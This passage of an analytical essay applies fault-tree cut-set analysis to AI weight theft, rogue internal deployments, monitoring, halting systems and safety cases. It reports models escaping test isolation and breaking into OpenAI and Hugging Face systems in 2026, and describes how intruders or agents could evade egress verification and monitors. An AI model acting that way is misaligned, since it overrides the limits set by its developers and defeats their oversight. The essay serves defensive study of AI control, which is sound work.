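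False alarms may be a greater burden than the computing. The paper gives their rate as below 1% in one place and below 0.01% in another, which would mean up to ten million or up to 100,000 false alarms per billion tokens checked. Staff cannot read that many individually, so they have to combine the evidence by user, by machine or over time. The best way to do this depends on how the intruder spreads the theft, which the defender does not know in advance. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) continues this work with tests designed to remain valid however long the monitoring runs.

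*Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that an attacker can double the usable share, which reduces the slowdown from a factor of 200 to about 100. In the example with two terabytes of daily output, exfiltration would then take 100 days instead of 200. A developer that uses this control in a safety case should therefore leave a wide margin.

Verification also depends on other controls to keep the trusted server and the records beyond the intruder's reach, to prevent anyone from predicting which messages the server will sample, and to ensure that every outgoing message belongs to a real request. It does not cover other channels, such as message timing. It also does not help if a model reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour, because the trusted server would produce the same answer and detect no mismatch. Verification is therefore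 a better defence against tampering by an intruder than against every way a model might exfiltrate itself.

The benefits of compression and verification should not be multiplied, because both partly limit the same thing, the number of bits each token can carry. Suppose exact compression reduces a token from 17 bits to 1.7, while verification leaves an intruder 0.5% of the original 17 bits, or 0.085. Compression then makes almost no difference as long as verification works. If verification fails completely, compression still raises the exfiltration time from one day to ten, so it serves as a backup that works on a different principle. Shorter answers reduce the number of tokens, so their benefit does multiply with that of verification.

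### When weights stop being large

Every calculation so far assumes that the weights are much larger than the legitimate output. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and require other controls if it does not hold.

A thief can steal a model faster by compressing its weights first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) finds that compression can reduce the time a theft takes by several orders of magnitude. A thief may accept a loss of quality that a company would not accept in its own product. A developer should therefore base its cap on the smallest version of the model that would still be dangerous, not on the size of the file on its servers. If that version is 50 times smaller, the cap of two gigabytes a day gives 20 days of protection instead of 1,000.

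The developer can also change the ratio without noticing. Its traffic grows as it gains customers, and a model that produces images or video sends out far more data than one that writes text. Better training methods may give a smaller model the same abilities. A cap that was adequate when the developer wrote its safety case could be inadequate a year later, even without a security breach. The safety case should therefore state the ratio it relies on and the value at which the case stops being valid.

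### Exits that are missing from the graph

The weights example has a single exit, e. Suppose the analysts find that a copy can also leave on a storage device or through a second network connection that has no cap. They have to replace e with e₁ + e₂ + e₃. They also discover a less protected copy at another site, which a thief could take without touching the main system. If d stands for that theft, the loss becomes

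(a·b + c)·(e₁ + e₂ + e₃) + d.

The minimal prevention sets have changed from {e}, {a, c} and {b, c} to {e₁, e₂, e₃, d}, {a, c, d} and {b, c, d}. Guarding the exits used to take the fewest controls and now takes the most. Every set now includes d, which protects the other copy.

Improving the cap soon stops helping much if the weights can still leave by other routes. Suppose the yearly chance of losing the weights is 2% over the guarded link and 0.5% by all other routes. A cap that makes theft over the link a hundred times rarer reduces the total from about 2.5% to 0.52%. Making that theft another ten times rarer reduces the total only to about 0.50%, so the money would be better spent on securing the other routes.

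Many of these exits come from ordinary business. A company may run its models in partners' data centres as well as its own, and Anthropic requires such partners to have equivalent security controls. The cap itself creates another exit, the physical media in the SL5 draft, because large transfers can no longer use the link. These media need their own approvals and records, or an employee could use a routine delivery to steal the weights.

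Blocking physical routes out of a data centre is possible but expensive. Greenblatt describes a data centre with a single entrance, thick walls, searches of everyone who leaves, and maintenance staff who work in groups and watch each other. He also proposes several separate monitors on the outgoing cable, made with different hardware, so that a single hidden flaw could not disable all of them. He still considers forcing thieves into physical attacks a big improvement. This seems right for most attackers, who would have to send someone to the site and risk arrest. It is less reassuring as a defence against states, which can recruit employees or interfere with equipment before it arrives.

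### Secrets small enough to fit through

An egress limit protects only large assets, but an AI developer's most valuable secrets also include algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make its models better or cheaper to train. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), identifies 44 attack vectors for stealing them. It cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A rival that stole a few years of such progress could save a lot of time and money, though it would still need data and hardware to train a model.

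A cap of two gigabytes a day can hold back the weights for 1,000 days, but it does not stop insights from leaking. The cap allows about 23 kilobytes a second, so a 50-kilobyte document explaining a new training method can leave in roughly two seconds. Insights exist in code, messages, documents and people's memories, so they may not need the network to leak. An employee can reveal one in a conversation or a conference talk. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted considered leaks through people and poor internal procedures highly feasible even for the least capable attackers.

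Insights have no comparable bottleneck to guard, so Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalisation. Each person and system gets only part of the information, so a complete insight exists in fewer places. This interferes with daily work more than an egress limit does, because researchers normally make progress by sharing ideas. A company could reasonably set different security levels for its weights and its insights, but its safety case should then make clear that the egress limit covers only the weights.

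An intruder may also not need to remove anything. Limits on outgoing data would not prevent a rogue deployment inside the data centre, which Greenblatt considers less harmful than a full theft but still a potentially huge problem.

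## Rogue deployment inside the developer's own data centre

An intruder who cannot get the weights past an egress limit can try to run the model where it is. Buck Shlegeris's 2024 essay for Redwood Research describes hackers who start an unauthorised copy on the developer's own machines and use it from outside, which gives them most of the benefits of stealing the model. An employee could also start such a copy for private gain, managers could start one in a power struggle, and someone careless could start one by skipping a safety step. An AI agent could start one if its work gives it access to its own weights.

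### Two classes of catastrophe

Shlegeris divides AI catastrophes into those that involve a rogue deployment and those that don't. A catastrophe with a rogue deployment has two stages. Something goes wrong while the safety measures are in place, so that a rogue deployment begins (L, for launch), and that deployment then causes the catastrophe (C). In a catastrophe without one, the safety measures are running the whole time but do not catch the model's harmful actions before it is too late (D, for direct). In the algebra of fault trees,

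catastrophe = L·C + D.

The minimal cut sets are {L, C} and {D}, and the minimal prevention sets are {L, D} and {C, D}. Every catastrophe that involves a rogue deployment requires the launch, but preventing the launch does not prevent D. Improving the control on launches therefore soon stops helping much, as with an egress limit when the weights can be exfiltrated by other routes.

A developer has good reason to concentrate on L rather than C. Shlegeris expects that a model of roughly human ability would need very many actions to cause a catastrophe, so working safety measures would have many chances to catch it. But launching a rogue deployment may take only a few actions, and those measures no longer apply afterwards.

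Direct catastrophes have no comparable event to guard against. Shlegeris's examples include a model that slips errors into intelligence reports until a government starts a foolish war, and one that sabotages safety research so that its developer trusts unsafe models. He says his argument could fail if a few actions could do enormous damage, for instance by corrupting the training of the next model, or if a developer promised its customers so much privacy that it could not watch for a long series of harmful actions.

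### The graph of an internal launch

A rogue deployment inside the data centre needs access to the weights (w), access to processors (p), a way to run the model (r) and no effective detection (n). If these were the only requirements, the top event would be w·p·r·n. This would be the only minimal cut set, so blocking any one of its four events would prevent the deployment.

But many approved jobs already have the weights, the chips and the software. An agent that retrains a model, for example, may have all three. If j stands for the misuse of such a job, then

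rogue deployment = (w·p·r + j)·n.

The minimal cut sets are now {w, p, r, n} and {j, n}, and the minimal prevention sets are {n}, {w, j}, {p, j} and {r, j}. Detection is the only single measure left that blocks both cut sets. A developer that secures its weights still has to deal with the jobs that may use them. Blocking r is the least promising option because software for running language models is widely available.

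These events are all harder to guard than an outbound network link. An egress limit works because someone stealing the weights has to move far more data than legitimate users do. Inside the data centre, legitimate jobs move far more data than a rogue copy would, because each job loads weights from storage onto the chips when it starts. A tight cap on that traffic would therefore stop ordinary work. Most of the chips are used to train or run models, so a rogue copy also looks much like any other job.

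A rogue deployment may also be very small. Shlegeris considers ten chips for one hour enough to be dangerous, because the model could use them to take thousands of unsupervised steps towards a longer-lasting deployment. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, that is ten chip-hours out of 2.4 million in a day, or about 0.0004%. Even a modest approved training job of 100 chip-hours would use ten times as much, so a limit on computing power strict enough to stop the rogue deployment would also stop most research.

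Rogue deployments are also hard to detect because a developer usually attaches its monitors to the jobs it knows about, and a rogue deployment is by definition a copy that those monitors do not cover. Finding one requires a check that works whether or not a job has a monitor, such as comparing what each chip is doing with the list of registered jobs.

### What the remaining cuts cost researchers

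Restricting access to the weights is probably the best place to start. The developer can keep them on servers that accept requests and return answers, so that neither staff nor AI agents can read the file. This would hardly affect people who only use the model, but it would greatly affect researchers who retrain it or study its inner workings, because they need the weights themselves or the numbers the model computes on the way to an answer. They would have to send their code to the protected servers, wait for approval and debug it with less information. The developer would also have to protect every retrained version and old copy that is still capable enough to be dangerous.

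Shlegeris thinks the seriousness of the threat depends on how much access AI agents need for their work. If they do a lot of research with direct access to weights, internal rogue deployments are probably a big problem. If they can work through a narrow interface, w becomes much harder to achieve and fewer approved jobs are worth misusing.

The developer can also set its scheduler, the program that assigns chips to jobs, to refuse any job that has no named owner, stated purpose or working monitor. This makes p harder for everyone, including intruders. The burden falls mainly on small, exploratory experiments, which researchers like to start within minutes and which most resemble a small rogue deployment. The control does little about j, because a scheduler checks a job when it starts, and the job may do something different an hour later.

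The remaining option is to restrict the permissions of approved jobs. Removing a permission has no downside if a job never uses it, but a researcher or agent may not know in advance which ones a project will need. Every refusal then delays the project while somebody decides whether to make an exception.

### Choosing which permissions to restrict

Pistillo, Faraone and Herman (2026), in *Backchaining Loss of Control Mitigations from Mission-Specific Benchmarks in National Security*, propose a way to choose which permissions to remove from an AI system. An organisation first tests the system on questions that resemble its real work. It then lists the permissions the system would need to act on its wrong answers. Finally, it removes the permissions needed only for the wrong actions. This applies the security principle of least privilege, which is to give each user only the access the job requires.

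Their worked example is an assistant that handles classified documents. An analyst with clearance for secret material asks for a summary of eleven pages of notes from a top-secret briefing. Some lines have no classification marking. The right response is to propose markings for a human to check and to leave those lines out of the summary. There are three wrong responses:

- The assistant marks all the unmarked lines top secret, which may hide material that the analyst is entitled to see.
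- It marks them all unclassified and includes them in the summary.
- It leaves them unmarked and includes them anyway.

Pistillo and colleagues remove two permissions, editing the notes (E) and summarising unmarked lines (U). The assistant keeps the permissions to summarise marked lines (M) and to return the summary to the analyst (T). Fault-tree algebra shows why it takes two restrictions to stop a leak. The assistant can leak a line by summarising it unmarked, or by adding a false marking and then summarising it as a marked line, so

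leak = (U + E·M)·T.

The minimal prevention sets are {T}, {U, E} and {U, M}. Removing T alone would block every route, but an assistant that cannot return summaries is useless. The right response also requires M, which leaves {U, E}. The method in effect gives infinite weight to every permission that the right action needs, then finds a cut among the others. Removing only U, the obvious choice, would leave the route through E and M open.

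Pistillo and colleagues assume that the organisation can enforce the restrictions. They acknowledge that test questions may be unrealistic or cover too few situations, and that a model may recognise that it is being tested. The last problem matters most here because a model planning a rogue deployment could give all the right answers.

The method is also less useful when legitimate and harmful actions need the same permissions. An agent that retrains models needs weights, chips and permission to run code, and so does a rogue deployment. Some restrictions would still barely interfere with legitimate work. An agent that experiments on a small model does not need to read the weights of the largest one, and an agent that submits jobs does not need to change the settings of the system that monitors those jobs.

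### OpenAI's single-compromise rule

According to a technical report by OpenAI, its models got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet during internal tests of hacking ability in July 2026, and broke into parts of the company's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

OpenAI described its response in an August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Right after the incident, it stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters on any job that could execute code or reach the internet through tools, then reviewed each job before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when the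 post appeared. OpenAI reported that these measures were very costly and delayed its research.

OpenAI designed the new network controls so that a single compromise of a job, or of a service that supports it, does not by itself give unauthorised access to the internet or to other internal networks. In a fault tree with that access as the top event and the compromises as basic events, this rule requires that no minimal cut set have size one. OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced permanent privileges. Both changes fit this rule, because a shared service or a powerful account can turn one compromise into access to many jobs.

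The rule is a useful minimum, but it does not limit the number of cut sets of size two. A hundred services form 4,950 pairs, and any number of those pairs might each be enough for an attacker. The rule also counts compromises rather than their causes, and one flaw may be enough to compromise two services that run the same software, as in the k-zero-day examples. OpenAI's technical report lists the independence of controls among the lessons of July, which suggests that the company is aware of this problem. A misconfigured control may also leave a way through without any compromise.

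The rule is weaker still if the attacker can try repeatedly. Suppose two barriers each stop 99.9% of attempts, independently. If the attacker has to beat both in the same attempt, it has about a 0.1% chance of succeeding in a thousand attempts. If it can stay past the first barrier while it works on the second, with a thousand attempts at each, it has about a 63% chance of beating each barrier and a 40% chance of beating both. The second barrier therefore adds much more protection if somebody quickly notices and repairs the first breach.

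Research on advanced models involves many attempts. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report by 日本時事新聞 on OpenAI's safeguards, says that the company once had 10,000 agents work on one mathematical problem. It also says that training involves huge numbers of actions that no human reviews individually.

The rule also addresses a different top event from rogue deployment. A job that already has the weights, chips and software does not need access to another network to start an unmonitored copy. In the tree for an internal launch, the rule makes w and p harder for an intruder who has to cross between networks, but it barely affects j.

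### Routes that nobody had drawn

On 20 September, about a month after OpenAI published the rule, a research model in a restricted training environment gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, and added blocks in two independent layers.

Both failures used routes that the company had not closed. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that before the July failure OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. OpenAI's technical report dates the first unexpected behaviour to May and a related outage to early July. Signs like these reveal links missing from the attack graph, but a developer can add them before anything serious happens only if somebody treats an odd result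 or a crashed service as a possible security problem.

The technical report also concludes that safeguards OpenAI already used on its public products would have recognised the July activity as unsafe. Before July, OpenAI did not monitor every training run and test that used tools, because it concentrated on those it considered most dangerous. This is a familiar way for a cut to fail, in which the control works but the analysts have misjudged which routes need it.

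OpenAI has since used its strongest models to search for further routes. The headings of OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, show that these models found new paths to the internet, ways out of hardened environments and ways for separate tasks to communicate. It is encouraging that OpenAI found these routes itself, but they show that it still did not know all of them after the July incident.

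A developer can estimate how many routes are still undiscovered by using a method that ecologists use to count animals. If one team of testers finds 20 routes, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. The teams have found 25 between them, so about five are still undiscovered. The estimate assumes that the teams search independently. Two teams of similar AI models would probably find the same easy routes and overlook the same hard ones, which would make the overlap too large and the estimate too low.

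In October, OpenAI also stopped giving its most advanced models live internet access during training. Campbell (2026), in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, connects the decision to the series of incidents. According to IANS's *Rogue AI threat* (2026), OpenAI's reasons were the current limits of alignment research, monitoring and the security of internet infrastructure.

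The ban makes the network boundary a much better bottleneck. As long as some training tasks use the live internet, the controls have to separate permitted connections from forbidden ones, and each exception is a possible route. If none are permitted, any connection is a reason for alarm. OpenAI now encloses training in three layers: a restricted environment for each job, a virtual machine that separates the job from the hardware, and a boundary around the whole cluster. The drawback is that models can't practise on the live web, so the company has to build offline substitutes.

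### Alarms and halts

OpenAI's monitoring has several stages because checking everything with a powerful model would be too expensive. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes. They pass anything suspicious to more capable automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern arising. If the alert involves a critical security boundary, staff should pause the job unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

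OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute (the computing power used to run the model) of the work it covers, though the share varies a lot between jobs. At that rate, if 50,000 chips were doing monitored work, the monitors would need about another 10,000. That is a lot of compute for one control, but locking up the weights or restricting permissions would take up researchers' time instead, which may be harder to buy than chips.

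An alarm does not stop anything by itself. In the tree for an internal launch, "no effective detection" (n) covers two failures. Either no alarm sounds (m), or an alarm sounds but nobody stops the job in time (h). Replacing n with m + h gives

rogue deployment = (w·p·r + j)·(m + h).

The prevention set {n} becomes {m, h}, so the single bottleneck needs two controls. If alarms fail to sound 10% of the time and halts independently fail 20% of the time, detection is ineffective in 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 = 28% of cases. Perfect monitoring would reduce that only to 20%.

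The September incident at OpenAI showed that this matters. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, but staff didn't stop the job until about two and a half hours later. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's kill switch failed. In this case m did not happen and h did. Even an instant alert would have stopped the job at most 15 minutes sooner.

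By November, OpenAI had a central system for halting jobs. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the company's safeguards from training to release, and OpenAI's *Control Room* describes the halting system, which stops a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps:

1. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identity of the job to stop.
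2. When the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission.
3. If Control Room has marked the job as stopped, the software refuses the request.

The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software caches earlier permissions. OpenAI is working to shorten this delay. At an assumed 50 tokens a second, an agent could write 1,750 tokens in 35 seconds, compared with 450,000 in two and a half hours. The check happens where the model runs, so it doesn't depend on each researcher building a stop function into a program.

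If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until service returns. A failure of the halting system therefore delays research instead of leaving a dangerous job running. The Swedish railway made the same choice when it turned its signals red after a disagreement. Such interruptions are easier to accept in research than in a public service with millions of customers, and OpenAI uses separate procedures for its public products.

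The 35 seconds cover only the halt. Under the August targets, an alert could take up to 30 minutes and a decision another 30, so the halt would take about 1% of the total time. To remove part of that delay, OpenAI now stops a job automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Automatic halts make sense where almost every alarm is serious, as in an environment with no permitted connections, but they would interrupt a lot of legitimate work if vaguer warning signs triggered them.

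A halt also can't undo what an agent has already done, such as changing a password or starting a program on another machine. Control Room can refuse only requests that pass through the software it is connected to, so it couldn't refuse those of an unauthorised copy running on separate software. The halting system therefore works best against the misuse of approved jobs (j), and the developer still needs controls on weights or chips against copies that start outside the normal system.

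### Internet access and rogue deployment

A model that reaches the internet has not necessarily started a rogue deployment. In both of OpenAI's incidents, the company started the jobs itself, and the models then reached systems that should have been closed to them. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the July intrusion the most severe activity of its kind the company has found, and attributes it to models resorting to unacceptable strategies to solve hard tasks rather than trying to run unauthorised copies of themselves.

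The July case is less clear-cut than the September one because OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. METR's definition requires that an agent run without human knowledge or permission, but an approved test has both. Shlegeris's definition depends on which safety measures still applied. A developer that switches off safeguards for a test deliberately creates some of the conditions of a rogue deployment, so it needs stronger isolation than usual while the test runs.

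A rogue deployment could operate entirely inside the data centre without using the internet. For example, an unmonitored copy of the model could alter the code or training data of the next model. Cutting off the internet makes such a copy less useful to somebody outside and makes the weights harder to move elsewhere, but it does not stop the copy from being launched.

The distinction matters more once a model leaves research and staff begin to use it. According to 日本時事新聞, the model can then reach the internet and OpenAI's internal messages, source code and infrastructure. OpenAI regards this as a major change in risk. Before staff get access, the company tests how the model behaves and how easy it is to monitor, partly by replaying records of earlier programming work. Afterwards it relies less on isolation and more on the model's training, automatic checks of risky actions and monitoring.

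This is also the stage where an agent comes closest to having everything on the list for an internal launch. If it can change the company's infrastructure, it may also be able to change the scheduler, the monitors or the halting system. A single permission would then undermine several controls at once, as access to room S does in the nuclear example. The developer can remove that permission by letting agents propose changes to these systems but requiring a human from a separate team to approve them. This can be done without much disruption, because few researchers need to change a monitor or a scheduler on a normal day.

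## Writing a cut-set argument into a safety case

After a developer has drawn its attack graphs and chosen its controls, it still has to convince a board or a regulator that the controls are good enough. Suppose a developer writes a safety case with the top claim that, over the next year, its weights will not leave its control and no rogue deployment will start. Nobody could promise this with certainty, so the developer adds the limit that each event must have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening.

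The scope needs equally exact wording. Google DeepMind has published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) found that the case did not define "severe harm" or make clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The hypothetical developer therefore lists the models, copies, sites and accounts its case covers, and the abilities of the attackers it assumes. It also has to choose between METR's definition of rogue deployment and Redwood Research's broader one.

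### Five supporting claims

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness: the graph contains every route that matters | separate analyses that agree, red-team results, records of past incidents | one credible route that nobody drew |
| Coverage: the controls block every minimal cut set, preferably twice | a computer check of every cut set, and an inventory of where each control runs | a server or account that a control leaves out |
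| Reliability: tests bound each control's failure rate | repeated attacks on each control under working conditions | tests that are easier than a real attack |
| Independence: the controls do not share causes of failure | a map of shared accounts, software and suppliers, and tests that attack several controls at once | one administrator who can switch off two controls |
| Upkeep: the developer updates the graph when the system or the model changes | a log of changes, with a named person who checks each one against the graph | a new data connection that went live before anyone checked it |

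In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for writing and checking safety cases, a claim must follow logically from its supporting claims (*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, 2024). Coverage, reliability and independence are not enough to meet this standard, because all three could hold for every route in the graph while a thief used a route missing from it. Bloomfield and Rushby would treat the claim that the graph is complete as a side-claim, a separate statement that justifies how the argument is divided up. When an argument goes through hazards one by one, its side-claim is that the analysts have found all the hazards and considered them both individually and in combination.

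Coverage is the easiest claim to check. In the weights example, controls on a, c and e block each of {a, b, e} and {c, e} twice, and a program can run the same check on millions of cut sets. The inventory is harder to interpret. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". A scan that finds the egress control on all 4,000 servers is a measurement. The developer needs a further argument to support the useful claim that no server can send data around the control.

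The developer can calculate how many tests a reliability claim needs. A control that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 random tests in a row, so 300 clean tests are fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. A rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. Testing alone can't establish much lower rates, such as those that aviation requires. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that aviation also relies on confidence from the design process. If engineers are already 95% sure that a system has no critical faults, a given number of failure-free test hours supports a prediction of about ten times as many failure-free hours. An AI developer could plausibly have such confidence in a simple hardware cap on outgoing data, but hardly in a language model that reviews other models' actions.

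Evidence for independence goes out of date. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) warn in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that ordinary variation in daily work can gradually erode independence. For example, two review teams may start out separate and later rely on the same AI assistant.

Maintaining a safety case involves several steps that all have to work. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) examined a safety case about cyber attacks. They were 48% confident that the developer would detect a new kind of attack within a day, 81% that it would then revise the case within five days, and 56% that it would take the system offline within another day. Multiplied together, these give only 22%. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues add that AI developers work to give their models some of the abilities that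 would invalidate DeepMind's case, so a case should state in advance which observations would invalidate it.

All five claims have to be true. If the developer is 95% confident in each, given the others, its confidence in the whole argument is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. To be 95% confident overall, it needs about 99% for each. Barrett, Fox and colleagues found that a seven-part fragment of a case needed about 99.3% for each part. Bloomfield and Rushby point out a flaw in this method, which is that deleting a claim raises the result. The developer could go from 77% to 81% by leaving out the independence claim. They no longer recommend the method for general use, but *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) keeps it for claims that build on one another, as these do.

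### The cost of a missing route

In the weights example, the chance of loss is 0.0069 without new controls. Suppose there is also a route that nobody has drawn, which is independent of the others and has a probability of 0.001. The table shows how this route changes the result.

| Events made ten times rarer | Loss according to the graph | Actual loss | Share due to the unlisted route |
|---|---|---|---|
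| none | 0.0069 | 0.0079 | 13% |
| e | 0.0007 | 0.0017 | 59% |
| a, c and e | 0.00007 | 0.0011 | 93% |

At first the missing route hardly matters. After the developer improves control e, its graph shows a loss of 0.0007, within the one-in-a-thousand limit, but the actual loss is 0.0017. Adding controls on a and c reduces the graph's figure by another factor of ten, yet the actual loss remains above the limit. As a developer guards the known routes better, unknown routes account for a larger share of the remaining risk.

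A possible missing route is a problem even if the developer doesn't believe one exists. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that the graph is complete, and thinks that a missing route, if there is one, would have a 1% chance of leading to a loss. That possibility alone adds 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the probability of a loss. To stay within the limit after improving e, the developer would have to be about 97% sure that the graph is complete.

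A missing route does much less damage if it still passes through the bottleneck. Suppose the analysts overlooked another way to reach the weights, with a probability of 0.01, but the thief still has to get the data out unnoticed. The loss is then 0.0078 before the improvement to e and 0.0008 after it, so the control keeps its full effect. The developer should therefore search first for missing routes that bypass its most important controls.

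### The nearest published cases

There does not appear to be a published AI safety case that uses minimal cut sets to argue against weight theft or rogue deployment. DeepMind's case comes closest in form. It argues that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human expert (s) and a basic awareness of its own situation (u) to cause severe harm, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of them. In the algebra of fault trees,

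severe harm = s·u,

so {s, u} is the only minimal cut set, and the absence of either ability breaks it.

The outside reviewers looked for a second cut set. They cited a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike that crashed 8.5 million Windows machines in July 2024 and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. They also cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million in 2012 after faulty code sent over four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. Neither case involved stealth. If v is a single harmful change that passes ordinary checks, the expression for severe harm becomes s·u + v, and tests of a model's stealth provide no evidence about v.

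The CrowdStrike example is stronger, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both incidents were accidents, so they don't show how easily a misaligned model could get such a change approved. But they do cast doubt on the claim that severe harm always requires exceptional stealth.

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, deal with completeness more openly. Their template is for arguing that a model does not add unacceptably to the risk of cyber attacks, and it includes a side-claim that the breakdown of risks is adequate. They accept that developers may be unable to foresee entirely new kinds of attack, and rely on monitoring after release and a plan to revise the case. This works less well against weight theft, because a developer can't recall a stolen copy the way it can withdraw a model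 that customers misuse.

### Looking for missing routes

Red-teaming is the most direct way to test the completeness claim. A team tries to reach the weights or start an unmonitored copy by any means the rules allow, preferably without seeing the developer's graph first. If the team succeeds by an unlisted route, the claim is false. If it fails, the result is much harder to interpret, because the team may have lacked time, skill or access. Suppose each team has a 30% chance of finding a certain hidden route. Five teams searching independently would all miss it about 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and teams with similar training would all miss it more often.

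Outside reviewers can also draw their own graph and compare it with the developer's. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues recommend that reviewers draw theirs before reading the developer's, so that it doesn't steer their thinking. Their own review took six people about four person-months in total. They also describe a type of route in which a current model weakens the company's safeguards, either on purpose or because staff rely on it too much, and a later model exploits the weakness. This would be easy to overlook in a one-year safety case, because the first step may happen before the period that the case covers.

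Another approach, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), examines how the parts of an organisation control one another. The analyst maps who gives instructions to whom and what feedback they receive, then identifies how each instruction could be unsafe, for example by coming too late. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) uses STPA to look for causes of loss of control, which ranges from a model rapidly copying itself to outside computers to a gradual loss of human influence.

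Carlucci and colleagues applied STPA and two related methods to a generic AI developer, based on public documents. They rejected fault trees because a tree traces harm to the failure of individual parts and can miss harm that arises when every part works as intended. For example, a monitor that raises an alarm after 30 minutes may meet its specification even though an AI agent needs only seconds to do the damage. They also found a named authority that could expand a model's deployment early, but no equivalent authority that could restrict it. Nobody was named as responsible for writing the access control rules, and code reviewers checked each change without looking at the cumulative effect of many changes.

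An analyst can add most of these problems to a fault tree once someone has thought of them, as with the late halt (h) in the tree for an internal launch. So the objection is mainly that fault trees are a poor way to discover such routes. Carlucci and colleagues also object that a gradual loss of control may have no clear triggering event. This matters less here, because stealing weights and starting a rogue deployment are both definite events.

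None of these methods can prove that a graph is complete, because each depends on what the analysts decide to include. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that different analysts would plausibly find different hazards from the same documents. A computer can prove that no path through the graph avoids the controls, but that proof doesn't cover paths missing from the graph. A developer can show at most that several different searches, by people with real access and a reason to succeed, have stopped finding new routes.

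### How Assurance 2.0 handles the remaining doubt

A reviewer who uses Assurance 2.0 attaches each doubt to the claim it concerns. Investigation turns the doubt into a defeater, a specific statement of what may be wrong. The developer then has to show that the defeater is false, change the system or the argument, or accept the defeater as a residual doubt. It may accept one only if the risk, meaning its likelihood combined with its worst consequences, is below a set threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby sort these risks into four classes:

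- A significant risk exceeds the threshold by itself, so the developer has to eliminate or reduce it.
- A minor risk is below the threshold, but many of them could add up. Ten might be acceptable and a hundred not.
- Manageable risks are a group of minor risks that stays below the threshold in total.
- Negligible risks are so small that even many similar ones together stay below it.

A finished case must contain only manageable or negligible risks. Bloomfield and Rushby also let a residual doubt represent a missing or unknown part of the argument, so the developer could formally record that the graph may lack a route. But in the example that doubt is 0.001, the entire limit. This makes it a significant risk, which the developer must reduce as well as record. For instance, the developer could add a control that also catches unlisted routes, such as a cap on all outgoing data, or have the case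 expire after three months instead of a year.

DeepMind's safety case lists several defeaters of its own argument but states that the argument should still hold in the near future. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues object that the case neither quantifies these risks nor explains why they are acceptable.

The final standard in Assurance 2.0 is that no credible new information would change the decision. That standard is very hard to meet in computer security, where researchers keep finding new flaws in old software. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the manifesto for the method, observed that traditional safety cases were floundering in security-focused applications.

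### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026) argue that work on AI safety cases uses the name of an established practice but neglects much of its content. In their view, AI researchers mostly picture a developer who tests a finished model and argues that it is safe to release because the tests found no serious problems. An aircraft engine, by contrast, is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its development, and tests are only one part of the argument for its safety.

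In established practice, engineers identify hazards from the start and try to eliminate each one, or reduce its likelihood or severity if they can't. A named risk owner then decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and the engineers keep a log of hazards until the system goes out of use. Feakins and colleagues warn that a safety case without this work can become "paper safety", a document used only to approve a decision already made. They also criticise a step in the template by Goemans and colleagues that supports a claim about new kinds of cyber attack directly with evidence, without an argument connecting the two.

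Goemans and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the older literature on safety cases offers only a foundation and may not transfer well to frontier AI. Buhl and colleagues noted the same year that some industries begin a safety case before they develop a system and update it throughout the system's life. Feakins and colleagues find that AI researchers have mentioned this practice but done little with it.

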